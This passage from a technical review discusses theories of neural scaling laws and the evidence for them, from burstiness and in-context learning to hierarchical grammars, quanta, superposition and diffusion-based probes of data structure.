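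Ordinary transformers showed the same trends but with different exponents. Zucchet and colleagues also trained them to recall which value followed a given key in a list of pairs, a task that an induction head can solve. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times longer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads form more slowly in longer contexts. It suggested that burstiness might act like a shorter context because it brings related items closer together.

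In the recall task, repeating keys within the context made learning up to four times faster, and using some keys more often across sequences made it up to twice as fast. These gains held on test data without repetition. But with too much repetition, some networks learned to pick the most frequent value in the context, a shortcut that fails when every key appears only once. Chan and colleagues had blocked the same shortcut by repeating a second character in their bursty sequences.

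### From image labels to language models

Singh and colleagues made the inputs slightly more like language by replacing the images with the vectors that represent tokens in LLaMA, a family of language models. In-context learning again faded whenever it appeared. The task was still to match items with labels, though, and they did not test large language models themselves.

Direct evidence links induction heads to in-context learning in language models. Research in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread found that language models acquire most of their in-context learning ability in one short phase of training, during which induction heads form. Changing the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time also shifted the gain in ability.

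Copying a label is a simple form of in-context learning. But a prompt such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:" does not contain the answer, so the model must work out from the examples that the task is to name capitals, and then recall Rome from its weights. The experiments with characters do not show that burstiness produces this ability.

Burstiness is also harder to define for text, which does not divide neatly into bursty and non-bursty sequences. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore measures how frequent and how reliable repetitions are. It defines frequency as the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token from the same context, with at least one different token in between.

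The closest language-modelling counterpart to Chan's experiments is *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025). They trained an eight-layer transformer to predict every token of artificial biographies of 50,000 people. Each biography gave the person's date and city of birth, university and subject of study. They tested whether the model could recall these facts when they were not in the prompt, whether it could find facts about unknown people in the prompt, and how it responded to prompts that contradicted what it had learned.

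When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use the prompt. When documents contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, it learned to do both, and learned to use the prompt first. But it then relied on the prompt too much, following it even when it contradicted facts the model had learned well.

Changing 1 per cent of the facts in the first of the two paragraphs corrected this, because the context was no longer fully reliable and the model gradually came to rely on its stored knowledge over the context. But if all people were equally common, its ability to use the prompt decayed, and by the end of training it answered 31.5 per cent of the questions about unknown people correctly. When people's frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1, it answered 84.0 per cent correctly, because rare people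 continued to make the context useful. The model relied on its weights for common people and on the prompt for rare ones. The Zipf distribution did not produce this balance without the changed facts.

These results support the main findings of Chan and colleagues in a setting much closer to real language models. Repetition within a document again encouraged models to use the context, and a skewed distribution let both kinds of learning coexist. The need for slight inconsistency is a new finding, which tasks with perfectly consistent labels could not have revealed.

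Kim and colleagues also examined saved training stages of Pythia, a family of language models trained on real text. These models, too, learned to use facts in the prompt before they could recall many facts, and at first they followed the prompt when it contradicted a stored fact. Later they tended to follow the stored fact instead, most strongly in the largest model examined, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike the networks trained on characters, this model kept its ability to use the context and still answered questions about unfamiliar items well at the end of training. These results resemble those from the artificial biographies and may have the same cause, but nobody varied the repetition or skew in Pythia's training text to confirm this.

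Later training can also reverse which answer a model usually gives when its prompt contradicts what is stored in its weights. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters gave the stored answer in 87 per cent of such conflicts and the prompt's answer in 5 per cent. After Kim and colleagues trained it to follow instructions, it gave the stored answer in 18 per cent and the prompt's answer in 78 per cent.

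## Does a power law in the loss need a power law in the data?

In the quanta model, the power law in the loss comes from unequal skill frequencies. In the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), the rules are equally likely, and the power law for next-token prediction comes from the levels of the tree instead. Learning each deeper level takes m² times as much data and multiplies the excess loss by f, where m is the number of rules per symbol and f is the share of strings that the grammar allows.

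RHM data do contain a power law, however. Moving up one level multiplies the distance between tokens by the branching number s and divides the strength of their correlation by m. The correlation therefore falls as a power of distance, with exponent log m/log s. So the two accounts differ on whether the power law that matters in the data is in frequency or in distance. Other researchers have obtained a power law in the loss from data with neither.

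### Unequal rules in a hierarchy

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, put both ideas into one model. They gave the rules at one level of an RHM a Zipf distribution and left the rules at all other levels equally likely. A symbol at the chosen level uses its k-th rule with probability p_k ∝ k^(−(1+a)). (They write f_k for p_k.)

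Suppose the unequal rules are at the bottom level, the task is classification, and there are v classes. The correlation between the label and a string from the k-th rule is proportional to p_k, while the sampling noise is proportional to √(p_k/P). Setting the two equal gives a separate threshold for each rule:

P_k = v m^(L−1)/p_k.

If all rules are equally likely, p_k = 1/m and this becomes the earlier threshold v m^L, which is 4,096 examples for v = m = 8 and L = 3. With the same values and a = 1, a network needs about 780 examples to learn the most common rule and about 50,000 to learn the rarest.

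After P examples, the network knows the rules up to a rank K proportional to (P/(v m^(L−1)))^(1/(1+a)). The rules beyond K have a combined probability proportional to K^(−a). An input contains s^(L−1) strings at the bottom level. If the grammar uses every possible string, the network has to recognise all of them to be sure of the label, so the error is

ε(P) = 1 − (Σ_{k≤K} p_k)^(s^(L−1)),

which for large P is proportional to

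s^(L−1) (P/(v m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a)).

This exponent is the same as in the quanta model and in Hutter's table of memorised items. But the network does more than recall examples, because the probability of any complete input falls exponentially with its length and most test inputs are new. The hierarchy determines when the power law begins, at roughly v m^(L−1) examples. Deep convolutional networks closely followed the predicted curves for several values of a and m. In a two-level tree, moving the unequal rules from the bottom level to the top made little difference.

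In next-token prediction, the threshold for detecting the correlation between the last token and a string from the k-th rule is

P_{ℓ,k} = v m^(2ℓ−1)/((1−f) p_k Σ_j p_j²),

where ℓ is the depth of the hidden symbols that the learner can infer, as before. (The paper's ℓ is larger by one.) The table applies this to the grammar used earlier, with v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2.

| Depth ℓ | Equally likely rules | Most common rule, a = 1 | Rarest rule, a = 1 |
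|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,365 | 230 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 21,800 | 3,700 | 58,000 |

Unequal frequencies blur the steps in the loss together, but each level still takes m² = 16 times as much data as the one before and multiplies the excess loss by about f. The frequencies change the minimum loss but not how quickly the loss approaches it, so the exponent remains log(1/f)/(2 log m) for every value of a. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this with transformers on a four-level tree with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, where the predicted exponent is 1/3. They varied the frequencies from equal for all rules to all the probability on one rule.

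The two tasks differ because only next-token prediction has a separate threshold for each level. In classification with equally frequent rules, the network learns every level of the tree at about the same training-set size and the error drops steeply, so a long tail can come only from rare rules. In next-token prediction, the levels produce a long tail even when the rules are equally frequent. Rare rules spread each level's threshold over a factor of m^(1+a), which is the same at every level.

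Rare rules can still dominate over a limited range. In a tree with a single level, transformers had to memorise the possible strings, and their excess loss fell as P^(−a/(1+a)). This range could be wide in practice, because real languages have very large vocabularies and may have only a moderate number of levels. The experiments made only one level unequal, and the researchers expect the same result when all levels are unequal but have not tested it.

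### Clusters with power-law sizes

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill uses a percolation model to explain why skill frequencies might follow a power law. The model represents all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same function gives the right answer for both. For example, two similar requests for a sonnet might be connected, but a request for a sonnet and a chess position would not be. Brill assumes that an input's format has nothing to do with its meaning, and therefore treats the connections as random. Each cluster of connected points corresponds to a skill.

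All clusters are small if connections are rare, but one giant cluster contains most of the connected points if they are common. At the critical value between these two cases, clusters of all sizes exist, and in six or more dimensions the number of clusters of size x is proportional to x^(−5/2), whatever the details of the grid.

To turn sizes into frequencies, Brill calculates the probability that a random point lies in a cluster of size x or larger. This probability is proportional to x^(−1/2), and Brill takes it to be proportional to the rank of a cluster of size x. The k-th largest cluster then has a size proportional to k^(−2), so a = 1.

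This step is doubtful. The rank k of a cluster of size x is normally the number of clusters at least as large, which is proportional to x^(−3/2). The sizes would then be proportional to k^(−2/3), which declines too slowly for the quanta model to produce a power law. Brill's simulations don't test this step, because they grow each cluster from a starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way as the calculation.

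If a = 1 is nevertheless right, the model connects two older theories. Each cluster has about four dimensions, and a learner approximates the function on it gradually. The error on a cluster falls as n^(−r), where n is the number of training examples from that cluster. Brill puts r at 1/2 for a learner that copies the nearest example and at 1 for a typical neural network. The total excess loss then has two parts:

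- Clusters that are too rare to appear in the training set contribute a term proportional to P^(−1/2).
- Clusters that the learner has seen but not yet learned well contribute a term proportional to P^(−r).

The slower term dominates when P is large. The model behaves like the quanta model if r is above 1/2 and as the manifold theory predicts if r is below 1/2, with an exponent that depends on the dimension of the data. The manifold theory also applies when there is one giant cluster. Far above the critical value, that cluster has as many dimensions as the whole grid, so the curse of dimensionality applies again.

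Brill argues that real datasets are probably near the critical value, because data far below it would offer little to generalise from and data far above it would be extremely inefficient to learn from. But the model includes no mechanism that would move data towards this value. The predicted data exponent of 0.5 is also higher than the 0.37 found in a reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments. Brill takes the gap as a sign that language models could learn more efficiently, but it could equally mean that the theory is wrong.

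### From Zipf's law to a limit on learning

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, takes a different route from frequencies to scaling laws. The argument has four steps:

1. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common item in a text has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)).
2. The number of different items in a text of P tokens then grows as P^(1/(1+a)), a relation known as Heaps' law.
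3. If every new item brings new information, the text's total information contains a part that also grows as P^(1/(1+a)). This is Hilberg's hypothesis.
4. The new information per token therefore shrinks as P^(−a/(1+a)), and a learner trained on P tokens cannot reduce its excess loss any faster than this.

The third step needs the strongest assumption. Dębowski proves this step for a Santa Fe process, in which every token names a fact and gives its value, as in "fact 17 is true". A fact's value is unpredictable at the first mention and always the same afterwards. Hutter's model is a special case.

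For any architecture, the data exponent can therefore be at most a/(1+a), and the parameter exponent at most a. Burstiness complicates the second step, because a text that keeps returning to the same words introduces new ones more slowly. Dębowski's theorem allows for this but then gives a weaker limit.

Measurements with a text-compression algorithm suggest that the information in the third step grows as about P^0.8. This gives a = 0.25, which limits the exponents to at most 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Dębowski notes that the exponents from early language models, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, are below these limits. But the reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments found exponents above them, 0.37 for data and 0.35 for parameters. If the theorem's conditions hold for these models, the growth exponent of 0.8 must be wrong for their training text.

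The last step requires only that new text keeps adding new information at a slowly falling rate, regardless of word frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues note that hierarchical models also satisfy a version of Hilberg's hypothesis, so a power law in the information content of text can arise even when all rules are equally likely.

### Random walks without a power law

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, looked for scaling laws in data without any power law. They created a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being connected. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node in random walks on the graph, where each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour.

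Nodes have 13 neighbours on average, and few have many more or fewer, so all nodes are about equally common. Correlations along the walk fade exponentially, and there is no hierarchy. The network only has to learn which nodes are neighbours.

The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. The best exponential fits had a mean squared error about 24 times as large for data and 7 times as large for parameters. Random walks on a graph whose connections do follow a power law gave similar results.

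A power law in the amount of data is not surprising here. A learner could count how often each node follows each other node, and the error in its estimated probabilities would shrink as 1/√P. The excess loss is proportional to the square of this error, so it would fall as 1/P. Power laws with an exponent of 1 therefore need no special structure in the data. This doesn't explain the small exponents of language models, or why the transformer improved more slowly than counting would.

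Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on data that increasingly resembled real text. The table shows average exponents.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
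| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents generally fall as the data become more like language, so the structure of the data affects them, even though a power law can appear without that structure.

There are reasons to be cautious about the random-walk result. The researchers compared power laws only with exponential curves, and their fitted exponents depended on the range of results they included. Each network also saw its data only once, so a larger dataset meant more training steps. The researchers suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activity even when the data have none, and that these might cause the power law in the loss.

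### Power laws that arise inside the network

Language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, using at most a few thousand numbers, a count called the network's width. A network can represent more features than its width by letting their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a small network that compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the list. The paper controls the amount of superposition by changing how training shrinks or enlarges the weights.

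With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features. Its loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the features it does not represent. If the frequency of the k-th most common feature falls as k^(−(1+a)), the loss falls as the width to the power −a, as in the quanta model. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

With strong superposition, the network represents all features, but each one slightly disturbs the others, and the loss is proportional to the squared overlap between the features' directions. When the directions are well spread out, this overlap is about 1/width, or 0.01 in 100 dimensions and 0.001 in 1,000. The loss was therefore roughly proportional to 1/width for several very different frequency distributions, including ones that were not power laws. Frequencies mattered again only when they were very unequal: when a was above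 1/2, the exponent rose to about 2a.

Four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, were consistent with this explanation. The overlap between their token representations fell roughly as 1/width, and their loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This is good evidence that superposition contributes to the effect of model size, although depth also increased with width in these families. Liu, Liu and Gore did not study the amount of data, so their result does not contradict explanations of the data exponent based on frequency or hierarchy.

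Another mechanism produces a power law in the number of training steps, S. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores, called logits, into probabilities. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) finds that softmax and the usual loss function together make the loss fall as S^(−1/3). The data need only have peaked distributions, meaning that a few answers are much more likely than the rest. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) uses toy models to extend this to the softmax in attention, and finds that the size of the logits grows with an exponent of 1/3.

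These two exponents are consistent with each other. If the loss is proportional to 1/z, where z is the size of the logits, its slope is proportional to 1/z². Gradient descent then increases z at a rate proportional to 1/z², so z grows as S^(1/3) and the loss falls as S^(−1/3).

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalizes such results into the hypothesis that the exponents are fixed, and that changes to the data or architecture affect only the constants in front of the power laws. This would rule out the frequency and hierarchical accounts as explanations of the exponents. The hypothesis is still unconfirmed, and the exponents in the table above count against it because they changed considerably while the architecture stayed the same.

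### Telling the mechanisms apart

A measured exponent is weak evidence about its cause, because different mechanisms can give the same value. The quanta model gives a data exponent of 1/3 when a = 1/2. The RHM with v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and equally likely rules also gives 1/3. The softmax mechanism gives 1/3 for training steps, which is also the data exponent if every step uses the same number of new examples. Several mechanisms may also operate at once, for example if superposition limits small networks while a lack of data limits large ones.

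Experiments that change one possible cause at a time would be more informative:

- Make the item frequencies more or less unequal. In the quanta model, the data exponent changes with a. In the RHM, the exponent for next-token prediction stays the same.
- Change how fast correlations fade with distance, while keeping the frequencies equal. The hierarchical account predicts a new data exponent, whereas the softmax account predicts no change.
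- Restrict the context, as Cagnetta and Wyart did with RHM data, and check whether the loss stops falling early. Cagnetta and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling by amounts calculated from the text.
- Record the loss on individual items. If frequency determines the order of learning, rare items should improve later than common ones that need equally distant context.
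- Change the amount of superposition while keeping the width fixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends testing whether interference between features predicts how the loss responds to changes in width or feature statistics, because matching exponents only motivate such a test.
- Vary the number of training steps separately from the amount of data, and measure the logits. The softmax mechanism predicts that they grow as S^(1/3).
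- Examine the internal activity of networks trained on random walks. If it contains no power laws either, the power law in the loss must have another source.

Several of these tests compare exponents, which are easy to misjudge. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted results from the Pythia language models and found that leaving the minimum loss out of the fit changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. An error that large could hide the difference between two theories, so each test needs a reliable estimate of the minimum loss and a wide range of training-set or model sizes.

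## Do real text and images have the assumed structure?

In 2026 Cagnetta and colleagues derived the data exponent of language models from two properties of the training text. They kept the central idea of the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), that more data lets a model use longer context, but assumed no grammar. Researchers can therefore test the theory directly on real text.

### From two measurements to an exponent

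The first property is the conditional entropy H_n, the uncertainty about the next token that remains for an ideal predictor who knows the n tokens before it. The researchers assume that it approaches its minimum H_∞ as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−g).

The second is the token correlation at distance n. For every pair of tokens, they take the frequency with which the second follows the first at that distance, and subtract the product of the two separate frequencies. Their vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, so each distance gives a table of 67 million numbers. The largest singular value of the table measures the strongest single pattern in it. They assume that this strength C(n) also falls as a power law:

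C(n) ∝ n^(−b).

(They write γ for g and β for b.)

Correlations at distance n stand out from the sampling noise, which is of order 1/√P, only once P exceeds a threshold proportional to n^(2b). The usable context is therefore

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2b)).

Suppose the model predicts about as well as anyone could from n* tokens. Its loss is then the conditional entropy at n*, and its excess loss is proportional to

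(n*)^(−g) ∝ P^(−g/(2b)).

The RHM is a special case with b = log m/log s and g = log(1/f)/log s, so g/(2b) equals the exponent derived earlier, log(1/f)/(2 log m).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are g = 0.325 and b = 0.88. Ten times as many tokens lengthen the usable context by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or about 3.7, which reduces the excess loss to 3.7^(−0.325), or about 65 per cent, of its previous value.

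Real text might not have fitted this scheme. If correlations decayed exponentially with distance, for example, the usable context would grow only as the logarithm of P, and the excess loss would fall more slowly than any power law.

### Measuring the two properties

Cagnetta and colleagues measured correlations by counting pairs of tokens. In TinyStories, the correlations followed a single power law over distances from 1 to about 200 tokens. In WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the slope changed at a distance of about 32 tokens, and they used only the part before the change. Both curves also had a small peak near 10 tokens, which they ignored.

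Counting does not work for the conditional entropy H_n, because there are 8,192⁴ (about 4.5 × 10¹⁵) possible contexts of just four tokens. The researchers instead trained language models and recorded their loss when exactly n earlier tokens were available. No predictor can have an average loss below H_n, so each loss is an upper bound on it. For short contexts, the losses stopped changing as the training set grew, which suggests they were close to H_n.

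Several kinds of model approached the same curve: transformers of the GPT-2 and LLaMA types, the state space model Mamba, and infini-gram, which looks up how passages matching the current context continue in the training text. If the remaining loss came from weaknesses in a particular design, such different models should have had different losses. Most likely, they were all close to H_n, which depends only on the text. This argument is weaker for longer contexts, where the losses were still falling.

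The table shows the measurements, the predictions and the exponents of trained GPT-2-style transformers.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent b | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent g/(2b) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
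| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The error estimates for g are probably too small. The TinyStories value comes from contexts of 1 to 16 tokens in one type of model, and other models and ranges gave values between about 0.31 and 0.34. For WikiText, only the first three context lengths had clearly settled. But the main uncertainty in the predictions comes from b.

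### Do trained models follow the prediction?

The researchers tuned the training settings for each size of training set and checked whether larger networks did better, so that the amount of data limited performance. The fitted ranges in the table are 95 per cent intervals, and all overlap with the predictions. The quanta model could also produce an exponent of 0.185 if *a* ≈ 0.23, but nobody has measured *a* independently in these texts.

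For TinyStories, the fitted exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger training sets. The theory predicts some flattening once the usable context approaches the network's maximum context length. A minimum loss above zero would also cause flattening, because the fits used total loss rather than excess loss.

The researchers also estimated g without subtracting a minimum loss. The comparison is still fair, because the slopes of the two total-loss curves should differ by the same factor of 2b. But the true exponents of the excess loss may be larger than the estimates of 0.185 and 0.141, so these estimates are not directly comparable with exponents from fits that include a minimum, such as the 0.37 from the reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments.

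A more detailed test uses a separate learning curve for each context length. Let L_n(P) be the loss of a model that has trained on P tokens and predicts from exactly n earlier ones. If the theory is right, the curves for different n differ only in scale. Going from 4 to 16 tokens of context, for example, should multiply the data needed by 4^1.76, or about 11, and the loss by 4^(−0.325), or about 0.64. Plotting n^g L_n against P/n^(2b) should therefore make all the curves coincide.

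The curves coincided closely for GPT-2-style transformers on both collections of text. The match became visibly worse for values of b outside its error interval and for values of g far enough from the measured one. The close match is stronger evidence than a single matching exponent because many curves have to agree at once.

LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves coincided best for b ≈ 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With g = 0.325, that would imply a data exponent of 0.25, yet their overall loss was compatible with the originally predicted exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

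### Fast learning within the usable context

The prediction holds only if learning within the usable context is fast. If the loss at a fixed context length approaches H_n as P^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and g/(2b). If δ were 0.1, for example, the TinyStories loss would fall with that exponent, and the measured correlations would no longer determine the scaling law.

To check this, the researchers used contexts of up to 12 tokens and training sets at least ten times larger than the threshold for each context. With that much data, the correlations are already clear, so any further improvement must come from better use of the same tokens. In a GPT-2-style transformer trained on TinyStories, δ was larger than 0.185 for every context length. This supports the assumption for short contexts, although each estimate of δ also depends on a fitted value of H_n.

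The largest usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Companies train models on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. If the TinyStories power law continued, 10,000 times as much data would lengthen the usable context about 190 times, to several thousand tokens. But the slope changes at 32 tokens in WikiText, which is a reason to doubt such extrapolations, because a steeper or shallower decline in correlations at long distances would change the exponent of the scaling law.

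The results also do not establish that text has a hidden tree. A hierarchy produces both power laws, but the derivation would also work if they had another cause. Cagnetta and colleagues conjecture that many deep architectures share the same exponents, but testing this would require further experiments.

### Searching for quanta in language models

To test the quanta model on real text, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary.

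The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and the researchers left it out. If the quanta model is right, the parameter exponent equals a, so the frequency of the k-th most common skill should be proportional to k^(−1.083).

In the simplest version of the model, every token has one of two losses, depending on whether the network has learned the required skill. The distribution of losses in Pythia does not have two peaks. Losses near zero are the most common, and their share grows with model size, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. This counts against the simplest version but does not rule out the general hypothesis, because skills could reduce the loss by different amounts and one token could depend on several skills.

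The researchers also tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. On some tokens, it dropped at a single size, as expected if predicting the token depends on one skill. They call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, and they call these polygenic.

This distinction makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because one skill can explain a sharp drop and many skills with small effects can explain a gradual decline. The sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run for each model size. Repeated runs could have provided evidence against discrete skills if the drops had occurred at different model sizes and averaged out to a smooth curve.

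### Clustering tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues then tried to identify the skills themselves. Their method assumes that two predictions use the same skill if they depend on the same parameters in the same way:

1. They chose 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with high confidence.
2. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that token.
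3. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions.

Many of the resulting clusters made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. Most clusters contained only one predicted token, but the reason to predict it was usually the same across contexts.

If the quanta model is right, the cluster sizes should follow the same power law as the skill frequencies. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, size fell roughly as rank to the power −1.24, compared with the expected −1.083. The researchers put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two values compatible.

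This agreement is weak evidence. An exponent of 1.083 ± 0.2 allows any value of a from zero to about 0.28. The measured slope would give a = 0.24, nearly three times the parameter exponent. Some of the curves were not clean power laws. The method also assigns every token to a single skill, which conflicts with the finding that most tokens seem to depend on several. Clusters of roughly equal size, or sizes that fell exponentially with rank, would have been evidence against the assumed frequencies.

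### Do models learn individual tokens in steps?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, studied individual tokens in much more detail. Their experiments comprise over 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and as many as 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They describe the loss on each token by an S-shaped curve,

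ℓ(x) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ/(1 + e^(λ(x−τ))),

where x is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The loss drops by Δ, the drop is centred on τ, and a larger λ makes it sharper. Wang and colleagues call τ the token's learning time.

Learning times had a long tail that roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. The drop in loss had nearly the same average shape for tokens learned early and tokens learned late. Combining this average shape with the distribution of learning times closely reproduced how fast the overall loss fell with training steps, data and model size.

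Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic, because if all drops are brief and about equally large, the average loss must fall in proportion to the number of tokens whose losses are dropping. The informative finding is that the drops are localised and differ mainly in timing, since the explanation would have failed if the loss on each token had followed its own power law throughout training.

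Wang and colleagues trained a network on artificial arithmetic problems of ten lengths, all equally common. The network learned the short ones first, and the overall loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. This supports the idea that the distribution of difficulty in the data shapes the learning curve.

They also used learning times to change how they trained a language model. From step 2,000, they gave more weight to samples with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The loss on held-out text then fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture.

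The results support stepwise learning, but not the stronger claim that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces. In three runs with different random seeds, the drops for the example tokens came at similar times, so such drops are less likely to be only noise. However, the fitted curve always has exactly one main transition, so it cannot distinguish one skill from several learned in close succession. The curve is also smooth, and Wang and colleagues use it as a simple description without claiming that learning follows it exactly. Better evidence for quanta would be groups of different tokens that need the same skill and improve together in every run.

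The order of learning fits both the frequency and the hierarchical accounts. Models learned rare tokens later than common ones, and they learned tokens later when predicting them well required a longer context. This delay grew steadily with context length, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens. But Wang and colleagues examined the two factors separately, and rare tokens may also tend to need longer contexts. A comparison that holds one factor fixed is still needed to show how much each contributes.

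### Adding noise to photographs and removing it

Experiments with diffusion models test for hierarchy more directly. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added a chosen amount of noise to photographs from ImageNet and had a diffusion model remove it. The result is a new picture that may resemble the original closely or only loosely.

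With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At about half of the full noising process, the picture's class changed abruptly, and the leopard could become a wolf. But the wolf's eyes, nose and ears still resembled the leopard's.

The researchers measured this on 10,000 photographs by feeding the original and new pictures into a network trained to classify images and comparing each layer's activity for the two pictures. In the last layer, which represents the class, the similarity dropped steeply at the transition. In the early layers, which respond to local details, it declined smoothly, and beyond the transition it was higher there than in any other layer.

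The RHM predicts the same pattern. Suppose an ideal algorithm that knows the grammar assigns an average probability p to the true symbol at one level of the tree. Averaging over random rules gives its probability one level up:

p′ = [p^s + f(1 − p^s)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)].

For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the share f of allowed strings is 1/4. If p = 0.4 for the visible tokens, it rises to 0.45 at the next level and to 0.99 after ten levels. If p = 0.2, it falls to 0.17 at the next level and after ten levels is close to 1/32, the probability that a random guess is correct. The boundary is at p ≈ 0.29. In a deep tree, a small increase in noise can therefore make the class unrecoverable, although the algorithm can still recover some individual tokens.

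This sudden change occurs only if sf < 1, when the grammar allows so few strings that neighbouring symbols can correct an error. If sf > 1, errors accumulate from level to level, and even a little noise makes the class of a very deep tree impossible to recover.

Data that fall into several separate clusters can also produce a sudden change of class, so such a change would not be enough to establish a hierarchy. But Sclocchi and colleagues show that models of clustered data do not reproduce the survival of details beyond the transition. The hierarchical explanation would have failed if the details had disappeared before the class. Earlier researchers had in fact concluded from individual pictures that only large-scale features survive strong noise.

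The test relies on the layers of a trained classifier to stand in for the levels of a hierarchy. It shows that local features can persist when the class changes, but it does not identify the parts of an image or the rules that combine them.

### Blocks of words that change together

The same method works for text if the noise hides tokens. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) hid a fraction of the tokens in WikiText passages and had a language model fill them in. They then recorded which tokens had changed and how strongly changes at different positions were correlated.

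In the RHM, replacing a hidden symbol changes many of the tokens below it together. With little noise, the algorithm recovers most hidden symbols, so only isolated tokens or small blocks change. Near the class transition, hidden symbols high in the tree begin to change, and the correlated blocks become very long. With still more noise, they become shorter again, so the theory predicts that block length peaks at an intermediate noise level.

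The researchers found such a peak in text. When they hid few tokens, single words changed. When they hid about 60 per cent, the changes were correlated over 7 to 8 tokens, and when they hid more, the correlations became shorter again. They also divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and compared an image-recognition network's descriptions of the patches. The blocks that changed together were largest at 60 to 70 per cent of the full noising process, where the class also changed.

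As a control, they studied random fields, which are continuous random patterns with long-range correlations but no hidden hierarchy. In these fields, the blocks kept growing up to the highest noise level. The same result in text or photographs would have been evidence against the hierarchical explanation.

This control shows that long-range correlations alone do not produce the peak. It is a better comparison for images than for text, which consists of discrete tokens. It would also be useful to test sequences of discrete tokens with realistic correlations but no tree structure. The peak in text covers only 7 to 8 tokens, so it is evidence of structure within phrases or short sentences, not across whole documents.

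### Language models with a built-in tree

Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, took the opposite approach and built a hierarchy into the learner. Their models, called tree-grams, predict a token from the n − 1 tokens before it. Each layer merges some neighbouring pairs of positions, roughly halving the number of positions, and the model learns from real text how to merge them. The models also use standard transformer components, but not attention.

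On TinyStories, tree-grams reached the estimated conditional entropy up to about n = 8. They did much better than the other n-gram models tested, including count-based and simple neural models. Infini-gram was among the models they outperformed, which suggests that its agreement with the entropy curve in the earlier experiments is limited to very short contexts.

The researchers also compared tree-grams with transformers that had the same parameter count, context length and number of training steps. Tree-grams did better than shallow transformers up to about n = 8, but deep transformers did better at longer contexts, tested up to n = 32. Das and colleagues point out that imperfect training methods may explain this gap. Another possible reason is that a tree-gram's merges have fixed positions, whereas phrase boundaries differ from sentence to sentence.

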